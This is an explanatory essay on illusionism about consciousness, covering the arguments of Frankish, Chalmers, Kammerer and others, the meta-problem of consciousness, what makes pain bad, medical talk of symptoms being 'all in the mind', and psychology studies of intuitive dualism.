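Many physicalists prefer the weaker view that felt qualities exist, but that we are wrong to think them private, indescribable or impossible to be mistaken about. Frankish doubts that this view is stable, because once physicalists have taken those features away, they have to say what remains beyond a power to make us think that a felt quality is present. He admits that they can simply accept an explanatory gap, as Papineau does, but he would rather treat felt qualities as an illusion he can explain.

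Illusionists usually disagree with Churchland about beliefs. To be under an illusion is to represent something as true when it isn't, so their view requires that people have beliefs, or at least some kind of mental representation.

### An after-image, step by step

Suppose a woman stares at a blue square for half a minute and then looks at a white wall. She sees a yellowish-orange square, much like the after-image that Smart discussed. An illusionist might explain what happens like this:

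1. Her visual system has adapted to blue, so the white light from the wall produces an unbalanced signal. Her brain enters a state that represents an orange square on the wall.
2. Her brain also keeps track of its own states, but only roughly. It registers the state that represents orange and leaves out the cells, the adaptation and the many reactions that the state sets off. It represents all of this as one simple quality.
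3. She judges that something orange is present. It isn't on the wall, and a surgeon wouldn't find it in her head, so she concludes that it must be something beyond the physical.

She can be wrong about the wall, and she can correct that mistake by asking a friend to look. She can also be wrong about her own visual state, which no friend can inspect in the way she does. Smart thought that her report left the nature of this state open, but illusionists think that she misrepresents it.

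They have different theories of the second step. *Not Disillusioned* (2016), Frankish's reply to commentaries, discusses the neuroscientist Michael Graziano's theory that the brain uses a model of its own attention to control it. The model leaves out the mechanisms of attention, and when someone attends to an apple, it represents her as having a sort of private mental hold on the apple's colour and shape. Graziano imagines a robot with such a model reporting that its hold on the apple has no physical properties. He dislikes the word "illusion", because attention is real and the model is a useful caricature of it. Frankish agrees about the model, and says the error is the further judgement that we are acquainted with an inner world of felt qualities.

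A false representation can still be a reliable sign of something. The psychologist Richard Gregory built an object that, from one particular angle, looks like a Penrose triangle, a solid figure that can't exist in three dimensions. People who see it from that angle are badly wrong about its shape. But if they had to pick out the objects that create this illusion, their best method would be to see which ones fooled them. Similarly, the woman could be wrong about the nature of her visual state and still be right that she was in it.

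Frankish presents illusionism as a general approach rather than a finished theory, in 2016 and again in *The ethical implications of illusionism* (2024), and admits that he is "hand-waving" about how brains represent qualities that nothing has. Georges Rey, who also defends the approach, concedes that colour experience is especially hard to explain this way. The second step might explain why the woman finds the orange simple and hard to describe, but it doesn't yet explain why orange looks the way it does to her.

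### Explaining the belief without the experience

Chalmers (2018), in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, asks why people think that consciousness is hard to explain. He calls this the meta-problem. When people say such things they are behaving in a certain way, so he counts this among the easy problems, which scientists should be able to solve. Chalmers is not an illusionist, but he sets out an argument that illusionists could use if scientists succeed:

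1. There is a correct explanation of our beliefs about consciousness that is independent of consciousness.
2. If there is, those beliefs are not justified.
3. Therefore our beliefs about consciousness are not justified.

Philosophers call this a debunking argument. Some people argue the same way about religion, explaining why people believe in gods without supposing that there are any. Anyone who accepts the argument's conclusion loses the usual reason for thinking that people are conscious, although the argument doesn't prove that nobody is.

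Chalmers describes three ways to resist the argument that experience is an illusion. We could say, as Balog does, that an experience is part of any belief about it, so no explanation of the belief could leave the experience out. We could say that we are directly acquainted with our experiences, and that this justifies our beliefs about them whatever causes those beliefs. Or we could question whether an explanation that doesn't mention experience is really independent of it. A scientist might explain why a man believes there is a table in front of him by describing only light, nerve cells and particles. The explanation never mentions a table, but the man isn't deluded, because some of those particles make up the table that caused his belief.

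The reply about the table seems the best of the three, and it especially suits physicalists. If the man's toothache is a brain state that makes him say his tooth hurts, a neuroscientist who traces the causes of his words has described the toothache without using the word "toothache". Papineau argues in *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'* that Chalmers overlooks how well orthodox physicalism, which keeps experience real, handles the meta-problem. Property dualists who think that felt qualities have no effects can't use the table this way, so the argument is a greater threat to their view.

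Frankish replies to the point about acquaintance that a brain has to represent an experience to report it, remember it or even think about it, and representations can be wrong. Even if acquaintance gave us certainty, it wouldn't make anything we say or think certain. An illusionist can answer the table example by pointing out that hidden wires may cause an audience to believe that a magician is floating without making the belief true. The debunking argument therefore can't settle whether the brain state behind the word "hurts" is like the table or like the wires, and we still have to find out.

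Even so, Chalmers admits to some discomfort. If our brains would lead us to say exactly the same things without any experience, it looks like luck that what we say is true. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who complained that on Chalmers's theory the physical Chalmers writes papers that "just happen to be perfectly right, by a separate and additional miracle". Chalmers thinks realists, who hold that experience exists, should try to show that experience itself produces our judgements about it. White (2021), in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, doubts that research on the meta-problem will help much, because each of the main positions has its own account of why people say what they do, and we cannot tell which is correct.

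Frankish also argues from the oddness of felt qualities. They resist physical explanation, and only the person who supposedly has them can detect them. He thinks that when something has both features, the simplest explanation is that it is an illusion. If so, the explanatory gap and the conceivability of zombies, which dualists treat as evidence for their view, support illusionism at least as well. But the argument works only if we could be mistaken about having experiences at all, and many philosophers think we couldn't.

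### Whether seeming to hurt is the same as hurting

If Searle is right that, for consciousness, the appearance is the reality, then a man whose tooth seems to hurt is in pain, and illusionism is false. Galen Strawson also rejects illusionism. In a 2017 lecture that Chalmers quotes, he said that the thinkers who denied conscious experience had denied "something we know with certainty to exist".

Frankish replies that "seems" can mean two things. If it means that the man has an experience that feels like pain, then he does have an experience. But it can also mean that his brain represents him as having one, and a representation can be false. In *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, Shabasson (2024) argues for illusionism, starting from a similar distinction between a state that is like something for a person and the person's awareness of that state. In *The Realist Dilemma*, Beghetto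 also argues that illusionists can deny that appearance and reality coincide in the case of experience, which makes them harder to refute than most realists suppose.

Chalmers agrees that illusionism is coherent. His example is the impression most of us have that we see everything in front of us in full detail. He thinks this impression is false, and that we can have it just by judging that the detail is there, without a further, detailed experience. Illusionists say the same about all experience.

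Some experiments suggest that we can be wrong about what we experience. People often fail to notice that a colour in a picture keeps changing if something briefly covers the picture at each change. Dennett asked what realists would say about their own experience in such a case. If the felt colour kept changing and they missed it, they know their felt qualities less well than they thought. If it changed only when they noticed, felt qualities start to look like products of judgement. This is good evidence that we make mistakes about the details of our experience, but we can also be wrong about the details of something real, such as the street we live on.

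Jesse Prinz objects that an illusion made of beliefs would be too crude, because we can tell apart far more shades of colour than we have beliefs about. Frankish answers that the illusion may draw on the fine distinctions the visual system already makes, which needn't involve felt qualities. This would explain the number of shades we can tell apart, but not why any of them seem felt.

### Whether anything could be more certain

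Chalmers accepts that illusionism is coherent but thinks it is plainly false:

1. People sometimes feel pain.
2. If illusionism is true, nobody feels pain.
3. Therefore illusionism is false.

Chalmers models this argument on G. E. Moore, who pointed to his own hands to prove that there is an external world. Like Moore, Chalmers thinks his first premise, that people feel pain, is more certain than any philosophical premise someone could use against it. Illusionists answer that their theory predicts that people will find this premise obvious. Chalmers replies that his evidence is the fact that people feel pain, not the fact that they find it obvious. He concedes that realists can sound as if they are just stamping their feet.

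Frankish does not have to accept the second premise. He can say that people do feel pain, since they are in a certain bodily and mental state, detect it and badly want it to stop. Chalmers thinks this changes the subject, because the obvious fact about pain is that there is something it is like to have it.

The argument's strength depends on how much illusionists deny. Nobody needs a theory of phenomenal properties to know that a tooth hurts, so it isn't certain that a hurting tooth has any property that only philosophers have described. But Chalmers says that the hard problem arises as soon as there is something it is like to be us, whether or not this is private, simple or nonphysical. To get rid of the problem, illusionists therefore have to deny that there is something it is like to be us, which "my tooth hurts" seems to imply. Frankish does say that experiences are like something for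 us, but he means only that we represent them to ourselves.

### Why this illusion is so hard to doubt

François Kammerer, who is sympathetic to illusionism, thinks its defenders have neglected the hardest part of their task. In *Can you believe it?*, he points out that they must explain why their view strikes so many people as absurd. Other illusions are easier to accept. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. People who measure the lines readily accept that they are equal, although they still look unequal. Even a man who is certain he has two hands can easily imagine that he is hallucinating them. But when he tries to imagine that he seems to be experiencing red but isn't, he can't form a clear idea of what that would be.

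We can imagine smaller errors about experience. In one example, students initiating a newcomer blindfold him, tell him a razor is about to cut his throat, and touch his neck with an icicle. He judges for a moment that he is in pain, and we can understand that he is wrong. It is much harder to imagine that he has no pain even though everything appears to him exactly as it would if he were in pain.

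Kammerer argues that Graziano's theory can't explain this, and nor can a similar theory that Derk Pereboom has explored. In *The illusion of conscious experience*, he suggests that the difficulty comes from a theory of mind that is built into us and that we use without noticing it. Simplified a little, it works like this:

1. A thing appears to someone when she is in an inner state, an experience, that resembles it more than any of her other possible states would.
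2. The appearance is false if she is in that state and the thing isn't there.
3. So an experience of red would falsely appear to her if she were in the state that most resembles an experience of red, but had no such experience.
4. The state that most resembles an experience of red is an experience of red.
5. So she would have to be having the experience and not having it.

Kammerer's illusionist holds that people have a built-in theory on which some inner states make things appear by resembling them, but that no inner state does this. Anyone who thinks about minds using this theory will find illusionism contradictory, whether or not illusionism is true. People have other mistaken theories of this sort, such as the idea that a moving object needs an inner push to keep it going.

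Kammerer offers only a possible explanation, with no experimental evidence that we have this theory. Realists have the simpler explanation that we can't conceive of the situation because it is impossible. But if Kammerer's account is even plausible, illusionism's apparent absurdity is weaker evidence against it than it seems. That would matter, because this apparent absurdity is probably the main reason people reject the view.

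### Defining experience by examples

Mandik (2016), in *Meta-Illusionism and Qualia Quietism*, is sceptical of both realism and illusionism about phenomenal properties. He complains that philosophers use terms such as "phenomenal property" and "what-it's-like-ness" to define one another. If the terms have no clear content, we can't usefully ask whether anything has such properties, or whether we are under the illusion that something does.

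Schwitzgebel, in *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, tries to avoid this circularity by using examples. His positive examples include the taste of a drink, a mental picture of the Eiffel Tower, sudden fear after a near-accident on the road, and dreams. His negative examples include the growth of your fingernails, your readiness to answer "twenty-four" before anyone asks you what six times four is, and a display that flashes too briefly for you to see. Experience is the most obvious feature that the first group shares and the second lacks. He compares this to teaching someone the word "pink" by showing her a pink shirt and cherry blossom, along with some things that are red or pale blue. She can understand the word this way without a theory of colour.

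Schwitzgebel deliberately leaves open whether experience is private, indescribable, nonphysical or always as it seems, and guesses that none of these is true of experience in general. But he wants his definition of experience to leave room for wonder, so that we can still ask, for example, whether a snail has experiences.

Frankish accepts the definition and says that it suits illusionists well. They agree that the positive examples have something in common, but they think it is a set of physical properties and inner representations that lead us to judge that we have felt qualities. Schwitzgebel had already said that he didn't mean this, because a snail presumably makes no judgments about its own experience, and we can still wonder whether it has any. But people who named water by pointing at it didn't mean H₂O either, even though they were pointing at H₂O. Frankish can say that scientists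 will discover what experience is in the same way.

On this defence, experience is whatever the examples share, so if they share something real, experience exists. Calling it an illusion is then misleading unless we say which description of it is false. Frankish also needs to say which of the states in his account the examples share. If it is the inner representation, a teething baby who can't yet represent her own states would have no experiences. If it is the underlying sensory state, she might have many, and so might the snail. In QOSHE's essay *Introspection and Consciousness* (2026), the philosopher Walter Veit argues that consciousness evolved to help animals make difficult trade-offs. An animal could presumably weigh food against danger without having any beliefs about its own mind.

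Scientists have a similar problem with definitions. Ned Block has long held that people can have experiences they cannot report or use in reasoning. In 2026 researchers were still arguing over whether to call something conscious only if the person can report it or use it in reasoning. That definition would make Block wrong whatever the experiments found.

Niikawa (2021), in *Illusionism and definitions of phenomenal consciousness*, asks where illusionists and their opponents disagree, given that they define experience differently. Some of the dispute seems to be about words. Frankish and a physicalist such as Papineau can agree on every fact about the man's brain, and both can say that his tooth hurt all night and that aspirin helped. By the test that separated dew from the monster under the bed, Frankish has eliminated little of what the man would tell his dentist. He has more trouble with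 what the man says about how the pain feels. Frankish compares such talk to a theatregoer's remark that King Lear's anguish was heart-breaking, when there was no anguish on the stage. But the theatregoer can go backstage and see that the actor is in good spirits, while the man has no similar way to discover that his pain lacks the feel he describes.

Frankish and Chalmers disagree about substance, not just terminology. Suppose scientists could explain every sensory state, every inner representation of it, and everything people say and do as a result. Frankish expects that we would gradually feel less need to ask why any of these states hurts, while Chalmers thinks the question would remain unanswered.

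## What calling a mental state unreal costs in ethics and medicine

If Frankish is right, a toothache has no felt quality and only seems to have one. But most people would say a toothache is bad because of how it feels, so illusionists like him have to explain what else could make it bad. Galen Strawson thinks they can't. Frankish quotes him as saying that if illusionists are right, "no one has ever really caused anyone any pain".

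### What would make pain bad

In *The normative challenge for illusionist views of consciousness*, Kammerer imagines a man, Piotr, who wakes every night and spends an hour in the most excruciating pain imaginable, unable to move or speak. He then falls asleep again, and by morning he has forgotten everything and behaves as he always has. Almost everyone would say these hours are bad. They seem bad because of how the pain feels, since they leave no trauma or unpleasant memories.

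Even illusionists can find this intuitive, just as people who don't believe in dragons can agree that dragons would be frightening. Kammerer thinks illusionists have three options, all of them uncomfortable:

- They can say that only felt qualities could make anything good or bad. It follows that nothing in the world is good or bad.
- They can say that felt qualities would make some things good or bad, but that other things do too. Pain can then still be bad, though probably less bad than people think.
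- They can deny that felt qualities would make anything good or bad. They then have to explain why Piotr's case seems to show that they would.

Kammerer, an illusionist, thinks our pains have no felt quality and leans towards saying that pain is less bad than people think. Suppose Piotr's pain does have a felt quality, and that this is enough to make it bad. If our own pains are exactly as bad for some other reason, that reason would apply to Piotr's pain too, so his pain would have two separate sources of the same badness. Kammerer thinks this would be an amazing coincidence. But if pain is less bad than people think, torture and factory farming may be less bad too.

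Illusionists still need to say what makes pain bad. Kammerer thinks the most promising answer is that people in pain dislike it and want it to stop. This would explain why a masochist's pain may not be bad for him. But Kammerer also imagines a man called Andrei, who feels bliss every night while his brain and his functional states are exactly like Piotr's. If dislike is just a functional state, Andrei's nights are as bad as Piotr's, which is hard to accept. Illusionists also say that introspection misleads us about our experiences, so it is unclear why they should accept it as evidence that pain is bad.

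Frankish replies that we don't imagine what Kammerer asks us to. To picture Piotr's nights, Frankish recalls the worst pain he has ever had and imagines something like it or worse. If illusionism is true, the pain he recalls was a functional state all along. He then adds the thought that Piotr's pain is more than functional, but this is only a theory about the pain and doesn't make it hurt more. When people imagine Piotr's zombie twin, they think of a few abstract desires and judgements instead of remembering a pain, so the twin seems better off.

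Frankish also tries to imagine Piotr having the felt quality of pain without the reactions. Piotr would not be tense or frightened, his heart would not race, he could think about whatever he liked, and he would not want relief or even believe that he was in pain. Frankish doubts that he can imagine this, and certainly doesn't find it worse than having all the reactions without the felt quality. He concludes that pain is bad because it seizes our attention, disrupts our thoughts and makes us desperate for it to stop.

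This is a good reply to the argument from Piotr, and it also weakens the argument from Andrei. Someone in bliss who is also desperate for it to stop is hard to imagine, so we should not rely much on intuitions about him. Frankish's account also explains why surgeons care more about conscious pain than about pain signals in an anaesthetised patient, because those signals don't seize anyone's attention or make anyone desperate. He says that states like conscious pain reliably cause people to believe that they are in a bad state, and that this is enough to justify the belief. Similarly, a driver can know that her brakes are failing without knowing how brakes work.

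### Blame and promises

If there are no beliefs or intentions, it is hard to see how we could blame people fairly. Suppose a cook serves a guest peanut sauce and the guest dies of an allergic reaction. If the cook didn't know about the allergy, it may have been an accident. If she knew and wanted him dead, it was murder, although her movements may have been the same. Churchland could reply that neuroscientists will find a better way to tell these cases apart. But they would have to find out whether the cook's brain had registered the allergy and used this information to choose the sauce, which is very close to finding out whether she knew.

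Suppose a cook is on trial for murder after a diner died from eating a meal the cook made. A mental fictionalist, who treats talk of mental states as a useful fiction, could let the jury ask whether, according to folk psychology, the cook meant to kill the diner. But nobody should go to prison for something that is true only in a fiction, unless the fiction reflects a real difference between cooks who kill deliberately and cooks who kill by accident.

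Posłajko has less trouble with blame because he accepts that people have beliefs, but discrimination is a harder case for him. Suppose an employer believes that mothers of small children are unreliable, and rejects a mother who also lacks a licence that the job requires. Whether the employer discriminated depends on whether she acted on her belief about mothers. If beliefs never cause actions, nobody acts on a belief in the ordinary sense. Posłajko can say that an inner state made her reject the applicant, and that this state is part of what makes it true that she holds the belief. A court could probably accept that, but it would have more trouble if her memory worked as Ramsey and colleagues thought their network did, because there might be no fact about which belief she had used.

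Promises depend less on what happens in anyone's head. If a man promises to feed his neighbour's cat while secretly planning not to, he has still promised, and the neighbour can complain when he doesn't turn up. J. L. Austin stressed this because otherwise anyone could escape a promise by saying he had never meant it. People could therefore still make promises even if intentions were not real. But the neighbour relies on the promise when he goes on holiday because people who promise usually intend to do what they say. An eliminativist needs another explanation of why people usually keep their promises.

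### "All in the mind"

When doctors say that nothing is wrong with a patient, the patient may hear a philosophical claim that the doctors rarely intend. Suppose a woman has a weak leg and normal test results. A doctor who tells her that the weakness is "all in the mind" may mean only that the tests found no damage, but she may take this to mean that she is faking, mad or imagining things. The doctor could call the weakness functional instead.

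Doctors call weakness functional when it comes from how the nervous system is working rather than from damage to its structure. They can often find positive signs of it. For example, a patient may be unable to push her leg down when she tries, yet that leg pushes down by itself when she lifts the other one. This shows that the nerves and muscles can work, but not that she is pretending, because she may be unable to use them at will.

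For *Changes in Patient Discourse*, researchers interviewed ten Chinese patients with physical symptoms that doctors had linked to psychological causes. Seven described reactions such as anger, frustration or confusion when a doctor said that nothing was wrong with their bodies or suggested that they see a psychiatrist. One had waited half an hour for a five-minute appointment, in which the doctor glanced at a scan and told him he was fine. In *Junior doctors’ experiences of managing patients with medically unexplained symptoms*, some doctors said they avoided suggesting psychological or social causes because patients might feel disbelieved.

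Clearer reassurance may not be enough. In *Why Reassurance Fails in Patients with Unexplained Symptoms*, Rief, Heitmüller and colleagues (2006) played a recorded medical report to 33 patients with unexplained symptoms, 22 with major depression and 30 healthy people. The doctor in the recording rejected most of the possible medical explanations. When the listeners later recalled how likely the doctor had thought those explanations were, the patients with unexplained symptoms gave higher estimates than the other two groups. The result doesn't show why, but people who know that they hurt may find it hard to accept "we found no disease" as a complete answer.

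It often isn't a complete answer, because people can feel pain even in a foot that a surgeon has amputated.

### Waiting for a scan

People make the opposite mistake when they accept that a state is real only after a scan has shown it. Critics call this neuro-realism. For example, a journalist might wonder whether the pain relief patients get from acupuncture is an illusion, then report that brain imaging has shown it is not.

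Scientists learned which brain activity goes with pain by scanning people who said they were in pain, so if such reports were worthless, the scans would be worthless too. People also first checked thermometers against what felt hot, and we now trust thermometers more than our skin because they measure heat in the bathwater itself. Pain, however, is something the patient feels. A scan may help with a patient who can't speak, but if it regularly contradicted sincere reports of pain, we should conclude that it was a bad test for pain.

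Brain evidence also changes what people expect of an illness. *Are You a Closet Dualist?* (Berent and Sansiveri, 2025) reviews evidence that people think depression is more likely to be inborn and unchangeable if it shows up in the brain than in a test of reaction times. People also expect psychiatric conditions linked to the brain to last longer, and attach more stigma to them. So a doctor who tries to comfort a depressed patient by telling him his illness is real because it is in his brain may leave him with less hope.

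If a patient's gloomy thoughts are brain processes, a therapist who changes the thoughts also changes the brain. A disorder's biological or genetic origin therefore doesn't imply that psychotherapy will help less, though even trained clinicians expect this. Kim argued that thoughts are not causes distinct from brain processes, which is different from saying that thoughts have no effects.

People make similar mistakes about dyslexia. Berent and Platt (2021), in *Public misconceptions about dyslexia*, found that people thought reversing letters was a more severe symptom than having trouble decoding words. They also thought letter reversal was more likely to be inborn and to affect the brain, although decoding words depends on the brain too.

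### Whether people are natural dualists

The psychologist Iris Berent thinks such mistakes come partly from intuitive dualism, a tendency to see the mind as separate from the body. In one test, people read a list of 80 traits and say which would show up in a brain scan. Half are thoughts or knowledge, such as being able to tell right from wrong, and half are emotions or actions, such as anger or squatting down. In *Davinci the Dualist*, Berent and Sansiveri (2024) report that people in earlier work expected 50 per cent of the thoughts and 66 per cent of the other traits to show up. In a new group of 20 people, the figures were 34 and 58 per cent.

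This test may not measure dualism very well, because someone who thought the mind was entirely physical might give the same answers. Squatting happens at a particular moment, when a scanner could detect it, while being able to tell right from wrong is a lasting ability.

Berent (2023), in *The illusion of the mind–body divide is attenuated in males*, asked 240 people which traits would appear in a replica of someone's body and which would survive death. They expected knowledge and beliefs to appear in the replica less often than emotions and actions. If they thought knowledge depended less on the body, they should also have expected it to survive death more often, but that difference was not statistically significant.

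Berent (2023), in *The “Hard Problem of Consciousness” Arises from Human Psychology*, found both effects in the 56 people whose answers she analysed, but she had told them to assume that there is an afterlife. This instruction made a large difference in the 2024 study. The 20 people who received it were 13 percentage points more likely to say that thoughts would survive than that other traits would. Among the 20 who did not receive it, the gap was only 3 points, and hardly anyone expected any trait to survive.

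Larger surveys have had mixed results. Hoogeveen, Altay and colleagues, in *Does She Still Love and Feel Hungry?*, told 10,195 people in 24 countries a story about a grandmother who had just died. Only 5 per cent said she could still be hungry, but 42 per cent said she could still know things and 59 per cent said she could still love. People were more likely to say these states continued when a priest in the story explained her death than when a doctor did. Yet in most countries the most common answer was that all these states had stopped. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2021), in *Intuitive dualism and afterlife beliefs*, studied six populations and concluded that people can think like dualists, but by default expect mental states to end at death.

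Berent and Sansiveri's 2025 study tested for a dualism that people might not admit to. Participants had to decide quickly whether words fitted pairs of categories. In the first experiment, 32 students recognised body words faster when "body" appeared with "object" than when it appeared with "stuff", but the pairing made no difference for mind words. In later experiments, people responded more readily to mind words when "mind" appeared with "airy" than with "solid", even if they rejected dualism when asked directly. However, people can associate two things without believing that they go together, so these results don't establish that the participants believed in dualism.

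Berent also asked people about Jackson's story of Mary, the scientist who sees red for the first time. The 25 people in the analysis thought seeing red was more likely to show up in her brain than what she already knew about colour vision. They seemed to find experience easier to fit into the physical world than knowledge, whereas philosophers usually find it harder. Berent concludes that the hard problem arises partly from human psychology. However, property dualists also expect Mary's brain to change when she sees red, so people who expect an experience to show up in a scan need not think it is physical.

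### What each denial denies

Suppose a woman's back hurts and she believes that she has slipped a disc, but a scan shows a normal spine. Someone who says that her pain "isn't real" could mean any of these things:

- The doctors found no tissue damage.
- There is no distinct cause, such as a disease in her back.
- She isn't in pain.
- Her pain isn't as it seems to her.

The scan supports the claim about tissue damage. It may have missed a disease, and it gives no reason to think that she isn't in pain. Her belief about the disc is false, but it is still a belief, and it may be keeping her off work.

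Philosophers who deny that mental states are real, or are distinct from brain states, mean something else again.

| Position | What it denies | What it implies about her |
|---|---|---|
| Dualism | That everything about her mind is physical | She is in pain and has the belief. |
| Identity theory | That her pain is anything distinct from a brain state | Her pain exists and has all the effects of that brain state. |
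| Nonreductive physicalism | That pain in general is one type of brain state | She is in pain, and so is an octopus that is in pain for different physical reasons. |
| Pattern realism | That her belief must be a separate item in her brain | She has the belief if it fits what she does and would do. |
| Posłajko's non-realism | That beliefs form a natural kind or cause actions | It is true that she has the belief, but it isn't what keeps her off work. |
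| Eliminativism about belief | That anyone has beliefs | She doesn't believe that she has slipped a disc, but she may still be in pain. |
| Illusionism | That her pain has the felt quality it seems to have | She is in pain and wants it to stop. |

Suppose a doctor doubts a woman's report of pain. Among philosophers who call mental states unreal, only those who deny that pain exists, as Feyerabend seemed to, would say that she isn't in pain, and they would have to say the same about everyone else. Illusionists say that her pain isn't as it seems, but they say this about the pain of a man with a broken leg too. Neither view therefore gives the doctor a reason to believe him and doubt her.
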